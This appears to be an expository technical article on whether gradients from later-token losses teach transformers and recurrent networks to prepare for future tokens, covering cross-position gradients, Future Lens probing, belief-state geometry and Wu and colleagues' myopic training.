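# Do gradients from later tokens teach sequence models to prepare for the future?

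## How later losses reach earlier computation

A causal sequence model is a neural network that predicts each element of a sequence from the elements before it. Large language models are the most familiar kind, and their elements are tokens (words or pieces of words). To train one, developers run it over existing text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that it gives those tokens more probability.

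This procedure scores only predictions of the next token, yet researchers have found information about tokens beyond the next one inside trained models. One possible reason is that each weight update reflects how the computation at one token affects predictions many tokens later. This happens because the network applies the same weights at every token, its computation at later tokens uses results from earlier ones, and the training loss sums the errors at all of them. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked whether this teaches models to prepare for later tokens, or whether the apparent preparation is a by-product of predicting the next token well. The answer matters for interpreting a model's internal activity, because there is less to explain if everything the model computes at a token serves the immediate prediction. Wu and colleagues suggest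 that such a model might also have safety advantages.

### Predicting the next token from given text

Write the text as $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and call each place in it a position. At position $i$ the model runs one forward computation on the token $x_i$, with access to what it computed at earlier positions, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss at that position is

$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

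With natural logarithms, $\ell_i$ is 0.69 if the model gave the real next token a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if the probability was 1/100. The training loss is the sum of the $\ell_i$ over all $n$ positions where the model makes a prediction. Some papers divide the sum by $n$, which rescales everything below by the same constant.

Most current language models are transformers, which work in layers. After each layer the model holds a vector at every position, the hidden state, and the next layer updates it in two stages: attention brings in material from other positions, then a feed-forward block processes the result at each position separately. For the attention stage, the layer computes three vectors from each hidden state, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions up to $i$ and takes a weighted average of the corresponding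 values:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_m)}\, v_j .$$

Real implementations also divide the products by a constant. The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask. Without the mask, position $i$ could copy the token it has to predict. The mask also keeps the keys and values at earlier positions the same as the text grows. A model that is generating text can therefore cache them and, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) explains, compute a query, a key and a value for the newest token only.

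So a hidden state contributes to the prediction at its own position and supplies the keys and values that later positions attend to. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* that these two functions compete, and they build an architecture that separates them.

In use, a language model samples a token, appends it to the text and predicts again. Bachmann and Nagarajan, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), distinguish this from teacher forcing, the mode developers use in training. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits teacher forcing to Williams and Zipser (1989). Under it, the model predicts every token from the true tokens before it, regardless of what it would have produced itself. Suppose the training text is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and the model, at "in", gives "France" a probability of 90%. It incurs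 a large loss, but the next input is still "Paris".

Since the inputs are known in advance, a transformer can process all positions of a training text in parallel and compute all the losses in one forward pass. Teacher forcing also removes one of the two routes by which an earlier position could influence a later one, because the token the model would have chosen at position $i$ never becomes an input. Later positions can still use the hidden state at position $i$, and gradients from later losses reach earlier computation through it.

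### One copy of the weights per position

The model uses the same weights, $\theta$, at every position. To see what each position contributes to the training signal, Wu et al. and Monea et al. treat the model as if each position had its own copy of the weights, with $\theta_1$ at position 1, $\theta_2$ at position 2, and so on. Both arrive at the same sum.

With separate copies, the loss at position $j$ depends on the copies at positions up to $j$ and on none after it, because of the causal mask. The total loss is

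$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j).$$

Now set all the copies equal to $\theta$. This is weight tying across positions. (An unrelated practice with a similar name uses one matrix for both the input and the output vocabulary.) A small change in $\theta$ changes every copy by the same amount, so the chain rule gives the total gradient as the sum of the gradients for the separate copies:

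$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The last step drops the terms with $j < i$. They are zero, since weights at a later position cannot affect an earlier loss. What remains fills a triangle. For four positions it looks like this:

| | loss $\ell_1$ | loss $\ell_2$ | loss $\ell_3$ | loss $\ell_4$ |
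|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights at position 1 | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_4$ |
| weights at position 2 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$ | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_4$ |
| weights at position 3 | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3$ | $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_4$ |
| weights at position 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_4}\ell_4$ |

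The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the direction in which the computation at position $i$ should change to improve the prediction at position $j$. On the diagonal, $i$ and $j$ are the same position. Entries to the right of the diagonal, where $j$ is later than $i$, are the cross-position gradients. Wu and colleagues describe them as the training signals that encourage a model to prepare for the future.

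A text with 4,096 positions has 4,096 diagonal entries and 8,386,560 off-diagonal ones. We can infer little from this count about how much the off-diagonal entries contribute to the sum, since many of them may be tiny or may cancel. Ordinary training uses backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, which produces the whole sum in one backward pass. Researchers have to do extra work to compute the entries separately.

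A loss can reach an earlier position by several paths. The loss at position 3 reaches the weights at position 1 directly if attention at position 3 draws on the hidden state at position 1. It also reaches them through position 2 if position 2 draws on position 1 and position 3 draws on position 2. Wu and colleagues write the cross-position gradient as a sum over all such paths. *AlphaToken* (2026), a paper on scoring the value of individual training tokens, uses a related decomposition, with one term for a token's own loss and one for later losses that come back through a single attention step. It stops at one step because each further step multiplies in another derivative. It estimates that the part of the gradient that passes through the attention scores shrinks in proportion to $d_h^{-m/2}$ for a path of $m$ steps, where $d_h$ is the width of an attention head, or by a factor of eight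 per step at a width of 64.

What counts as "earlier" computation depends partly on convention. When position $j$ attends to position $i$, the layer multiplies the hidden state at $i$ by key and value weights. Wu and colleagues assign those weights to $j$, which uses the result, while Monea and colleagues treat the keys and values as produced by $i$, where the hidden state is. The total gradient is the same either way, but the second convention moves some terms from the diagonal to the off-diagonal part. Under both conventions, later losses do not reach the feed-forward block of the top layer, because no later position reads its output.

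### What attention contributes and what tying contributes

The triangle's off-diagonal entries exist because later positions draw on earlier hidden states, not because positions share weights. Without attention to other positions, these entries would all vanish, whether or not the weights were tied. They would remain if every position permanently had its own weights. Learned position embeddings in transformers are a real example. Each embedding is a vector of weights that the model uses at only one position, and gradients from later losses still reach it.

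Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, make the same separation in experiments. They train transformers with one set of weights for positions before some point in the text and another set for positions after it. The later positions still attend to the keys and values of the earlier ones, and gradients still flow back through that attention.

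Tying the weights across positions adds all the entries into one update, which affects the computation at every position. A later loss can therefore change earlier computation even when it sends no gradient back to earlier positions. For example, if the diagonal entry for position 50 changes the weights, the computation at position 3 changes as well.

A model with one number as its weight is enough to show both effects. It has two positions with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its predictions are

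$$\hat{y}_1 = \theta_1 x_1, \qquad \hat{y}_2 = \theta_2 x_2 + \theta_1 x_1 .$$

The second prediction adds in the result from position 1, which plays the part of attention. The loss at each position is half the squared error, $\ell_i = \tfrac12(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$. Take $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, targets $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 3$, and start with both weights at 1. Then $\hat{y}_1 = 1$, which is exactly right, and $\hat{y}_2 = 2$, which is too low by 1. The three gradients are

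$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1 = (\hat{y}_1 - y_1)\,x_1 = 0, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2 = (\hat{y}_2 - y_2)\,x_2 = -1, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2 = (\hat{y}_2 - y_2)\,x_1 = -1 .$$

Changing the computation at position 1 cannot reduce that position's own loss any further. But if the two positions share one weight, that weight receives $-1$ from the diagonal and another $-1$ from the cross-position term. The total gradient is $-2$, so gradient descent increases the weight. The table shows the result of one step of size 0.1, with and without each of the two effects.

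| | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $\hat{y}_1$ (target 1) | $\hat{y}_2$ (target 3) | total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.500 |
| separate weights, no cross-position term | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.405 |
| separate weights, cross-position term kept | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.325 |
| shared weight, no cross-position term | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.325 |
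| shared weight, cross-position term kept | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.200 |

The bottom row shows ordinary training. The prediction at position 1 gets worse, from exact to 20% too high, but the total loss falls by more than half.

The two middle rows are identical. In one, the gradient from the loss at position 2 changed the weight at position 1. In the other, no gradient crossed between positions, and position 1 changed only because it shares its weight with position 2. No one could tell from the trained weights alone which of these had happened. Real models have the same problem on a much larger scale, and several of the experiments on this question were designed to address it.

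### The same sum in recurrent networks

Later losses also reach earlier computation in recurrent networks, the usual sequence models before transformers. A recurrent network carries one hidden state forward and updates it at each step from the previous state and the new input: $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t, \theta)$. The standard training method, backpropagation through time, treats this as a very deep network with a copy of the model for each time step, and sends the errors back through all the copies.

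Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write out the gradient that results. In the notation used here it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\, \frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial \theta} .$$

The symbol $\partial^{+}$ marks the immediate effect of the weights on $h_k$, with the previous state $h_{k-1}$ held constant. This is equivalent to giving step $k$ its own copy of the weights. Each term measures how the weights at step $k$ affect the loss at step $t$, and the double sum runs over the same triangle as before. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) makes the corresponding distinction for hidden states, between the error that reaches a state from the current step's loss and the error that accumulates through future states.

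Distance matters more in a recurrent network than in a transformer. The middle factor, $\partial h_t / \partial h_k$, is a product of $t-k$ matrices, one for each step in between. Pascanu and colleagues show that if the size of each matrix stays below some number $\eta < 1$, the product shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^{t-k}$. With $\eta = 0.9$ and a gap of 50 steps, at most about half a percent is left. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and it makes the triangle's entries far from the diagonal very small. In a transformer, attention lets a position draw on any earlier one in a single step, however far back it lies.

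Backpropagating through a long sequence takes a lot of computation and memory, so practitioners often truncate it by cutting the sequence into segments of length $L$ and letting no gradient cross from one segment to the one before. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes the usual method, which is to detach the hidden state at the boundary. The state still passes forward with the same value, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. With four positions and $L = 2$, the entries $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$ and $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_4$ remain, and the other four off-diagonal entries are dropped. *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017) points out that the truncated gradient is biased. It can be far from the true gradient even for long segments, and training with it sometimes diverges.

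Transformers that process text in segments differ in whether gradients flow from later segments back to earlier ones. Transformer-XL, a 2019 design for long texts, lets each segment attend to stored hidden states from the previous segment but blocks gradients through those states. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) passes information between segments through special memory tokens and lets gradients flow back through them.

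Detaching does not immediately change any prediction. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) notes that the gradient terms disappear "even when forward probabilities stay unchanged". Researchers can therefore remove only the influence of later losses on earlier positions while keeping everything the model computes. At $L = 1$, only the diagonal remains. The corresponding way to train a transformer is called myopic training, and it is the main experimental tool for finding out what later losses contribute.

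### What the later losses cannot reward

The later losses can change the hidden state at position $i$ in whatever way helps later positions, but they cannot reward the model for making a different token come next, because under teacher forcing the next token comes from the data. Next-token training therefore does not make a model steer towards text that is easy to predict.

Suppose half the texts in a corpus begin with A and half with B. After A the next token is always the same, and after B it is one of eight equally likely tokens. A model that has learned this gives A a probability of one half as the opening token, so its average loss on that token is 0.69. Its average loss on the second token is 1.04, all of it from the texts that begin with B. Raising the probability of A to 0.9 would increase the average loss on the opening token to 1.20 and leave the loss on the second token at 1.04,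 because half the texts would still begin with B.

In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the pseudonymous alignment writer janus (2023) argues that training on human text optimises a transformer for accuracy over the whole sequence but gives it no incentive to predict tokens that make the future easier to predict. Janus calls this property consequence-blindness and describes confusion about it as one of the most common in discussions of language models.

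Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment under the essay, gives an example that separates the two routes. A model has to output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. A shared first part processes the question, one small module produces the first answer, and another produces the second, with the first answer as an additional input. Suppose the second module is too weak to compute 89 from scratch but could add 55 and the number before it, 34. The first module might then output 55.0000000000034, hiding the 34 in the decimals. Under teacher forcing this doesn't help, because the second module receives the true 55 from the data, and the extra decimals only make the first answer less accurate. But the shared part receives gradients from both losses, so it can learn to carry the 34 in its internal representation, where the second module can use it.

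Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples changes this. There the model writes the text, a score arrives for the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In the standard method the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \Big],$$

where $R$ is the score for the whole sample. A score that depends on late tokens multiplies the gradient for early ones. Go back to the corpus with A and B, let the model choose the opening token itself, and reward it for how well it then predicts a second token that follows the old pattern. After A the reward is 0, and after B it is $-2.08$. The expected reward is $-2.08\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A, so training pushes $p$ towards 1. The model now has an incentive to produce the opening that makes its later predictions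 easy.

Pretraining on a corpus that already contains text from language models falls between the clear cases of pretraining on human text and reinforcement learning. In janus's view, the assumption that the data are independent of the model partly fails here, with effects that are unclear in theory and in practice.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and three questions

Cross-position gradients provide a training signal for preparation. Whether that signal changes what models learn is an empirical question, and Wu and colleagues propose two competing hypotheses about it.

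Pre-caching means computing a feature at one position because it lowers losses at later positions, even if it does not help the present prediction. For example, a text might pose the sum 38 + 47 and continue "The answer is 85". A model does not need the number 85 to predict "answer" after "The". The model is pre-caching if it already computes the sum at "The" and then uses attention to retrieve the result at "is", where it has to predict 85.

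Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help the present prediction also happen to help later ones. For example, a model learns to recognise a text as French at the second word because this helps it predict the third. Attention can retrieve the same information at the hundredth word, where it is still useful, but the model did not need losses from later predictions to learn to compute it.

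Large cross-position gradients would not by themselves show that a model pre-caches. The later losses may push the weights in the same direction as the diagonal terms, in which case removing the cross-position gradients would change little. The two hypotheses make different predictions when present and future call for different computations and the model lacks the capacity for both. According to janus, a transformer "can and will" give up some accuracy on the next token for accuracy further on. Another commenter, David Krueger, asked whether this would hold for a model of infinite capacity. Oesterheld thought it would not, because the trade-off comes from limited capacity. The scalar example supports this. Separate weights $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 2$ fit both targets exactly, whereas the best single shared weight, 1.4, misses both and leaves a total loss of 0.10.

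Circuit sharing, as Rofin and colleagues call it, is a third way for a feature to appear at positions where it is not immediately useful. The model learns the feature at positions where it is useful and then computes it at every position, because all positions share the same weights.

A claim that a model "plans ahead" can mean different things, so it helps to ask three questions. Does the hidden state contain information about later tokens? Does the model use that information when it reaches those tokens? Did the information come from the gradient of the loss at the same position, from the gradients of losses at later positions, or from learning at other positions that carried over because all positions share weights?

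Different experiments test whether information is present in a hidden state and whether the model uses it. To test for presence, researchers usually fit a linear probe, a linear map that predicts some property from hidden states. Wu and colleagues warn that a probe can overstate what a model represents if the probe learns to do the task itself, so its score means little without a sensible baseline. Even a probe without this flaw doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To test use, researchers alter a hidden state, or replace it with one from another run (activation patching), and check whether later outputs change.

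A feature's origin is the hardest to establish. As evidence that models compute things for later use, janus cites ROME, an interpretability study of how language models recall facts. On janus's account, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" retrieves the tower's location at once, although the next word is almost certainly "is" and the location matters only when a question about it comes up. Even if the information is present and later positions use it, the retrieval could have come about in any of the three ways. Many texts continue "The Eiffel Tower in Paris", where the location helps predict the words right after the name. Or the model may have learned to look up locations from other texts, at positions where the very next token depended on them. Researchers cannot tell which happened by inspecting the finished model, just as the final weights were not enough to tell in the scalar example.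 They have to either rerun training without the later losses or trace, update by update, which part of the gradient built the feature.

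## Later tokens decoded from a single hidden state

In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the "logit lens", a way to read a language model's developing next-token prediction from its middle layers. Pal, Sun and colleagues asked in *Future Lens* (2023) whether a single hidden state also contains information about the tokens after the next one.

Pal and colleagues studied GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The model uses its hidden state at "in" to predict the next token, "New". Pal and colleagues tried to decode "York" and "City" from the same hidden state.

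### Probes and transplants

Future Lens compares four methods for decoding later tokens from a single GPT-J hidden state. Two are linear probes fitted on 100,000 positions from the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus. One probe maps the hidden state directly to scores for every token in the vocabulary. The other estimates GPT-J's final-layer hidden state at a later position, which the model's own output step then turns into a token.

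The other two methods transplant the hidden state into a separate run of GPT-J. In the simpler one, the researchers give the model an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replace the hidden state at its last token with the one from "in". They then check whether the model continues with "New York City". A failure might only mean that the prompt was bad, so the other method uses a prompt optimised for each layer. Each of these prompts consists of ten vectors, which the researchers adjust by gradient descent so that the run with the transplant matches GPT-J's original predictions as closely as possible.

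A prediction counts as a hit when the method's top token is the one GPT-J itself predicts at that distance. The table shows hit rates for the second token ahead ("York" in the example) at layer 14, where the optimised prompt works best.

| Method | last token read has under 4 characters | last token read has 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe to vocabulary | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| linear probe to later hidden state | 24.9% | 24.4% |
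| transplant, fixed prompt | 21.8% | 18.0% |
| transplant, optimised prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% |

For comparison, a bigram table, which only records how often one token follows another, gets 20.1%. The best overall accuracy for later tokens is just over 48%, and it hardly falls with distance. The optimised prompt still reaches 46.9% on the fourth token ahead. Accuracy on later tokens peaks in the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the next token peaks at the last layer. Later-token accuracy also rises steeply with GPT-J's confidence. For the second token ahead, it is 26% when confidence is below 30% and 95% when confidence is above 90%.

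On the project's web page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023), Pal and colleagues write that by the time the model has read "Marty McFly from", "it already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future".

The experiments support a weaker claim. All the test positions are ones where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. In the transplant runs, the researchers also feed in the tokens that come before the one being tested. To test for "York", they feed in "New" after the transplant, and to test the fourth token ahead, they feed in the previous three. GPT-J can often guess "York" from "New" alone, which may be why accuracy falls so little with distance. The bigram baseline can't test this explanation fully because it covers only the second token ahead. The linear probes are better evidence because they receive only the hidden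 state. At layer 14 they beat the bigram baseline by roughly four to six points.

### The second word of a fixed phrase

Suppose a hidden state contained nothing except the model's probability $p(v)$ for each possible next token $v$. A probe could still guess the token after that:

$$\hat{p}(w) = \sum_v p(v)\, B(w \mid v),$$

where $B(w \mid v)$ is the share of cases in which $w$ follows $v$ in the corpus. If the model gives "New" a probability of 0.9, and "York" follows "New" 60% of the time, the guess for "York" is at least 0.54. The formula is linear in $p$, so a linear probe with enough training examples could learn the table $B$ itself. It would then decode "York" from a model that had computed nothing beyond the next token.

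The cause would be unclear even if the hidden state at "in" separated "New York" from "New Delhi" and "New Orleans", which no bigram table can do. GPT-J probably predicts "New" by recalling which city Madison Square Garden is in, so predicting "New" would already make the whole name available. This is the breadcrumbs explanation. But the loss on "York", one position later, also falls if the hidden state at "in" identifies the city, and the gradient of that loss flows back through attention. If this gradient taught the model to retrieve the name at "in", the model is pre-caching.

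Under either explanation, a probe finds "York" in the hidden state, and transplanting that state into another run carries "York" with it. Decoding accuracy, however high, therefore cannot show which explanation is right. Wu and colleagues cite these results as part of the motivation for their work.

### Three meanings of myopia

A few months before this work appeared, janus argued from the architecture and the training objective that language models should prepare for later tokens. The argument depends on distinguishing three properties that people call "myopia".

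Cognitive myopia means not thinking about the future at all. In janus's view, next-token training does not encourage it, because anticipating the future often helps with the immediate prediction. A model predicting the next move in a chess game benefits from working out how the opponent will reply. On a smaller scale, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that comes after it. The diagonal gradients are enough to teach this kind of anticipation, so finding it in a hidden state is not evidence that later losses shaped the model.

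A predictor has value myopia if it cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction. Janus argues that ordinary training discourages value myopia. As a claim about incentives, this follows directly from the cross-position gradients.

janus also predicts how trained models will divide their effort. On easy tokens they will probably spend most of their computation on preparing for later ones, and if a hard problem is coming up, they will work on it throughout the predictions in between. The gradient arithmetic does not imply this, since breadcrumbs might be enough or gradient descent might fail to find a way to prepare. The essay itself allows for a mismatch between a training goal and the model it produces, although the case it discusses is the reverse one, in which a myopic goal yields a model that is not myopic.

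Blindness to consequences concerns which tokens a model chooses, and it results from teacher forcing on text the model did not write. A model with this blindness could still devote much of its computation to later tokens.

The commenters mostly disputed the scope of these claims, as in the exchange about infinite capacity. Oesterheld's Fibonacci example shows that value myopia can differ between parts of one network. The first output module receives no gradient from the later loss, so training makes it value-myopic, but it would still learn to anticipate the later answer if that helped with its own. The shared part has to balance both losses. Matt Goldenberg doubted the separate claim that larger models often become aware that they are generating text rather than predicting existing text. If they do, their blindness to consequences is less certain, because such a model is in effect predicting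 itself. Another commenter reported seeing this too but could not share the outputs, and janus replied that a research group was still trying to measure the effect.

In the essay's one experiment on value myopia, janus and colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture trained eight transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, blocking the gradients through attention in four of them. Blocking the gradients reduced performance only slightly at the smallest size and more as the models grew. The essay gives no figures and includes a warning not to treat this as strong evidence.

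### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) first calculated what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, then looked for it in trained transformers.

Their training data come from hidden Markov models. Such a process has a few hidden states and emits a token each time it moves from one to another. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The predictor sees only the tokens. Its belief $\eta$ is a row vector with one probability per hidden state, and Bayes' rule updates it after each token:

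$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the old belief gave to $x$, so a belief also determines a next-token prediction. However, different beliefs can determine the same one.

One of their processes repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Its hidden states are "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random bit comes next", and the predictor initially assigns each a probability of 1/3. If it reads 0 and then 1, a random bit must come next, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. If it reads 1 and then 0, the 0 is equally likely to be the random bit or the start of the next repetition.

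| tokens read | belief (0 next, 1 next, random next) | probability that the next token is 0 | probability that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A model that computed only what it needed for its next prediction could treat these two histories alike, but it would need to tell them apart to predict the token after that.

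A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and a belief over more states is a point in a simplex, the equivalent shape in higher dimensions. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers with four layers and hidden states of 64 numbers on next-token prediction. They computed the exact belief for every possible input and fitted a linear probe, $b \approx Wa + c$, from the hidden state $a$ to the belief $b$.

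In a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. The probe recovered this fractal from the last layer's hidden states. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the probe again, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe had not produced the shape by itself. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. But Mess3 cannot show that a transformer keeps more than its next prediction requires. In this process the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so any model that predicts the next token accurately also contains the belief.

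The more informative process is Random-Random-XOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and leads to 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Suppose the tokens so far show that the latest one is the first bit of a triple. Whether that bit is 0 or 1, each of the next two tokens, taken alone, is a fair coin toss. The first bit affects only which pairs can follow, 00 or 11 after a 0 and 01 or 10 after a 1. A probe that predicts later tokens one at a time, like the linear probes on GPT-J, could not distinguish the two cases.

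The transformer's hidden states did reflect it. For each pair of beliefs, Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the two points their probe recovered from the transformer. These distances agreed closely with those between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and much less with those between the next-token distributions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

The probe needed the hidden states from all layers at once, because no single layer contained the full geometry. This is unsurprising for the last layer. Later positions never use its output, so the model can discard any information there that does not affect the next token.

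### Why store what attention can look up again?

Shai and colleagues explain the result by arguing that if a model dropped a difference that matters only later, it could not predict correctly once that difference mattered.

This argument is sound for a recurrent network, because the hidden state is the only thing it passes forward. A theorem by Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) implies that a recurrent network with the best possible next-token predictions must keep all information about the past that helps predict any part of the future. A transformer doesn't have this constraint. At the second random bit, it can attend to the first bit and compute the XOR then, even if it computed nothing in preparation at the earlier position. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and present it as a hypothesis that their results support.

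They also cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly, but its hidden states do not represent the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the geometry that the probe found, so something about training must produce that geometry.

Pre-caching could be the reason, with later losses having taught the model to compute the belief early for use at later positions. The belief could instead be a breadcrumb, since it also helps with present predictions. Whether the next token is predictable at all depends on the current place in the triple, which the model has to work out. Circuit sharing is also possible. Predicting the XOR at the second bit requires the place in the triple and the values of both bits, and the weights that learn to combine them there also run at the first bit. Some of the information needs no explanation,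 because the first bit's value is the input token at that position.

Shai and colleagues trained their transformers normally, keeping all gradients, so their experiment cannot separate these causes. They also did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs it represents, for example to carry out Bayesian updates.

In an online discussion of this work, one participant argued that transformers optimise for predictions across the whole text only as far as good next-token prediction requires it. They cited the small myopia gap that Wu and colleagues found in natural language, 0.12 for a model of GPT-2's size. Another participant replied that this makes a huge effect on typical text unlikely, but that there could still be a small effect there or a large one on other tasks. That participant also called the gap "pretty non-trivial", and a third expected the effect to grow considerably with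 scale.

The reply seems right about the limits of the evidence, but even a gap of zero would be consistent with the belief-state result. The gap measures how much worse a model predicts when trained without later losses, while the probe measures what its hidden states contain. Breadcrumbs or circuit sharing could produce the beliefs without later losses.

Later work on belief states has mostly addressed other questions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) looks for a cause in the architecture, describing how attention modifies the ideal Bayesian update and so changes the geometry. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents, computing the belief geometry exactly and testing whether a network learns it. To test the role of later losses directly, one could train a transformer on Random-Random-XOR without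 cross-position gradients and fit the same probe again.

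## Training without later losses, tested on a sum of sines

To find out what later losses contribute, Wu and colleagues trained pairs of transformers on the same data, one with ordinary training and the other with myopic training, which removes the cross-position gradients and keeps the rest of the update. In earlier informal experiments, janus and colleagues had also tried blocking these gradients. Wu and colleagues added a precise definition of a myopic model, a convergence proof and an artificial task in which preparing for later positions should help considerably.

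### Cutting the gradient inside attention

Every path from a later loss back to an earlier position runs through attention, so myopic training changes only the attention stage of each layer:

1. The layer copies the hidden state of every position and detaches the copy, as truncated backpropagation does at a segment boundary.
2. The layer multiplies the copies by its key and value weights, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which gives a key $\tilde k_j$ and a value $\tilde v_j$ for each position $j$.
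3. Position $i$ uses these keys and values for all earlier positions, but its ordinary key and value for itself:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_i)\, v_i + \sum_{j<i} \exp(q_i^\top \tilde k_j)\, \tilde v_j}{\exp(q_i^\top k_i) + \sum_{j<i} \exp(q_i^\top \tilde k_j)} .$$

The value of $a_i$ is the same as in ordinary attention because $\tilde k_j = k_j$ and $\tilde v_j = v_j$ numerically. A trained myopic model therefore runs like any other transformer.

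The gradient of the loss at position 3 reaches the query and feed-forward weights that position 3 applied to its own hidden state. It also reaches $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turned the copies into keys and values, but it stops at the copies. The model can therefore learn from this loss how to use the hidden states at positions 1 and 2, but not what those positions should have computed. The gradient can't reach position 1 indirectly through position 2 either, because that path would cross two detached copies.

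All positions can still run in parallel. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ as the matrices of queries, keys and values, and $\tilde K$ and $\tilde V$ as their detached counterparts, Wu and colleagues compute the attention weights for everything at once and then repair the diagonal:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q\tilde K^\top + \mathrm{diag}(Q(K - \tilde K)^\top)\big), \qquad \text{output} = A\tilde V + \mathrm{diag}(A)\,(V - \tilde V).$$

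Here $\mathrm{diag}$ keeps the diagonal entries of a matrix and sets the others to zero. The formula omits the causal mask. The corrections are zero in the forward pass and serve only to let each position's gradient flow into its own key and value.

Rofin and colleagues describe a version that stops the gradient one step later, after the layer has computed the keys and values. In that version, $W_K$ and $W_V$ receive gradients only through each position's attention to itself, not through later positions' attention to earlier ones. This seriously handicaps a model that has to use its context, so results from the two versions are hard to compare directly.

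### Weights that suit the present

What is myopic training supposed to produce? If every position had its own weights, the answer would be simple. Position 1 would have the weights that minimise $\ell_1$. Position 2 would have those that minimise $\ell_2$, taking position 1 as given, and so on down the sequence:

$$\tilde\theta_i \in \arg\min_{\theta_i}\, \ell_i(\tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_{i-1}, \theta_i).$$

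With one shared set of weights, it would be wrong to minimise $\ell_i(\theta, \dots, \theta)$. That choice would also adjust the computation at earlier positions for the benefit of position $i$, which is exactly what a myopic model should not do. So Wu and colleagues separate the two roles the weights play. Write $u$ for the weights at past positions and $w$ for the weights at the present one, and add up the losses:

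$$f(u, w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(u, \dots, u, w).$$

A set of weights $\tilde\theta$ is myopic if $w = \tilde\theta$ minimises $f(\tilde\theta, w)$. This means that if the past is held fixed as $\tilde\theta$ produced it, no other weights would do better on the present predictions. It is a consistency condition, like an equilibrium in a game.

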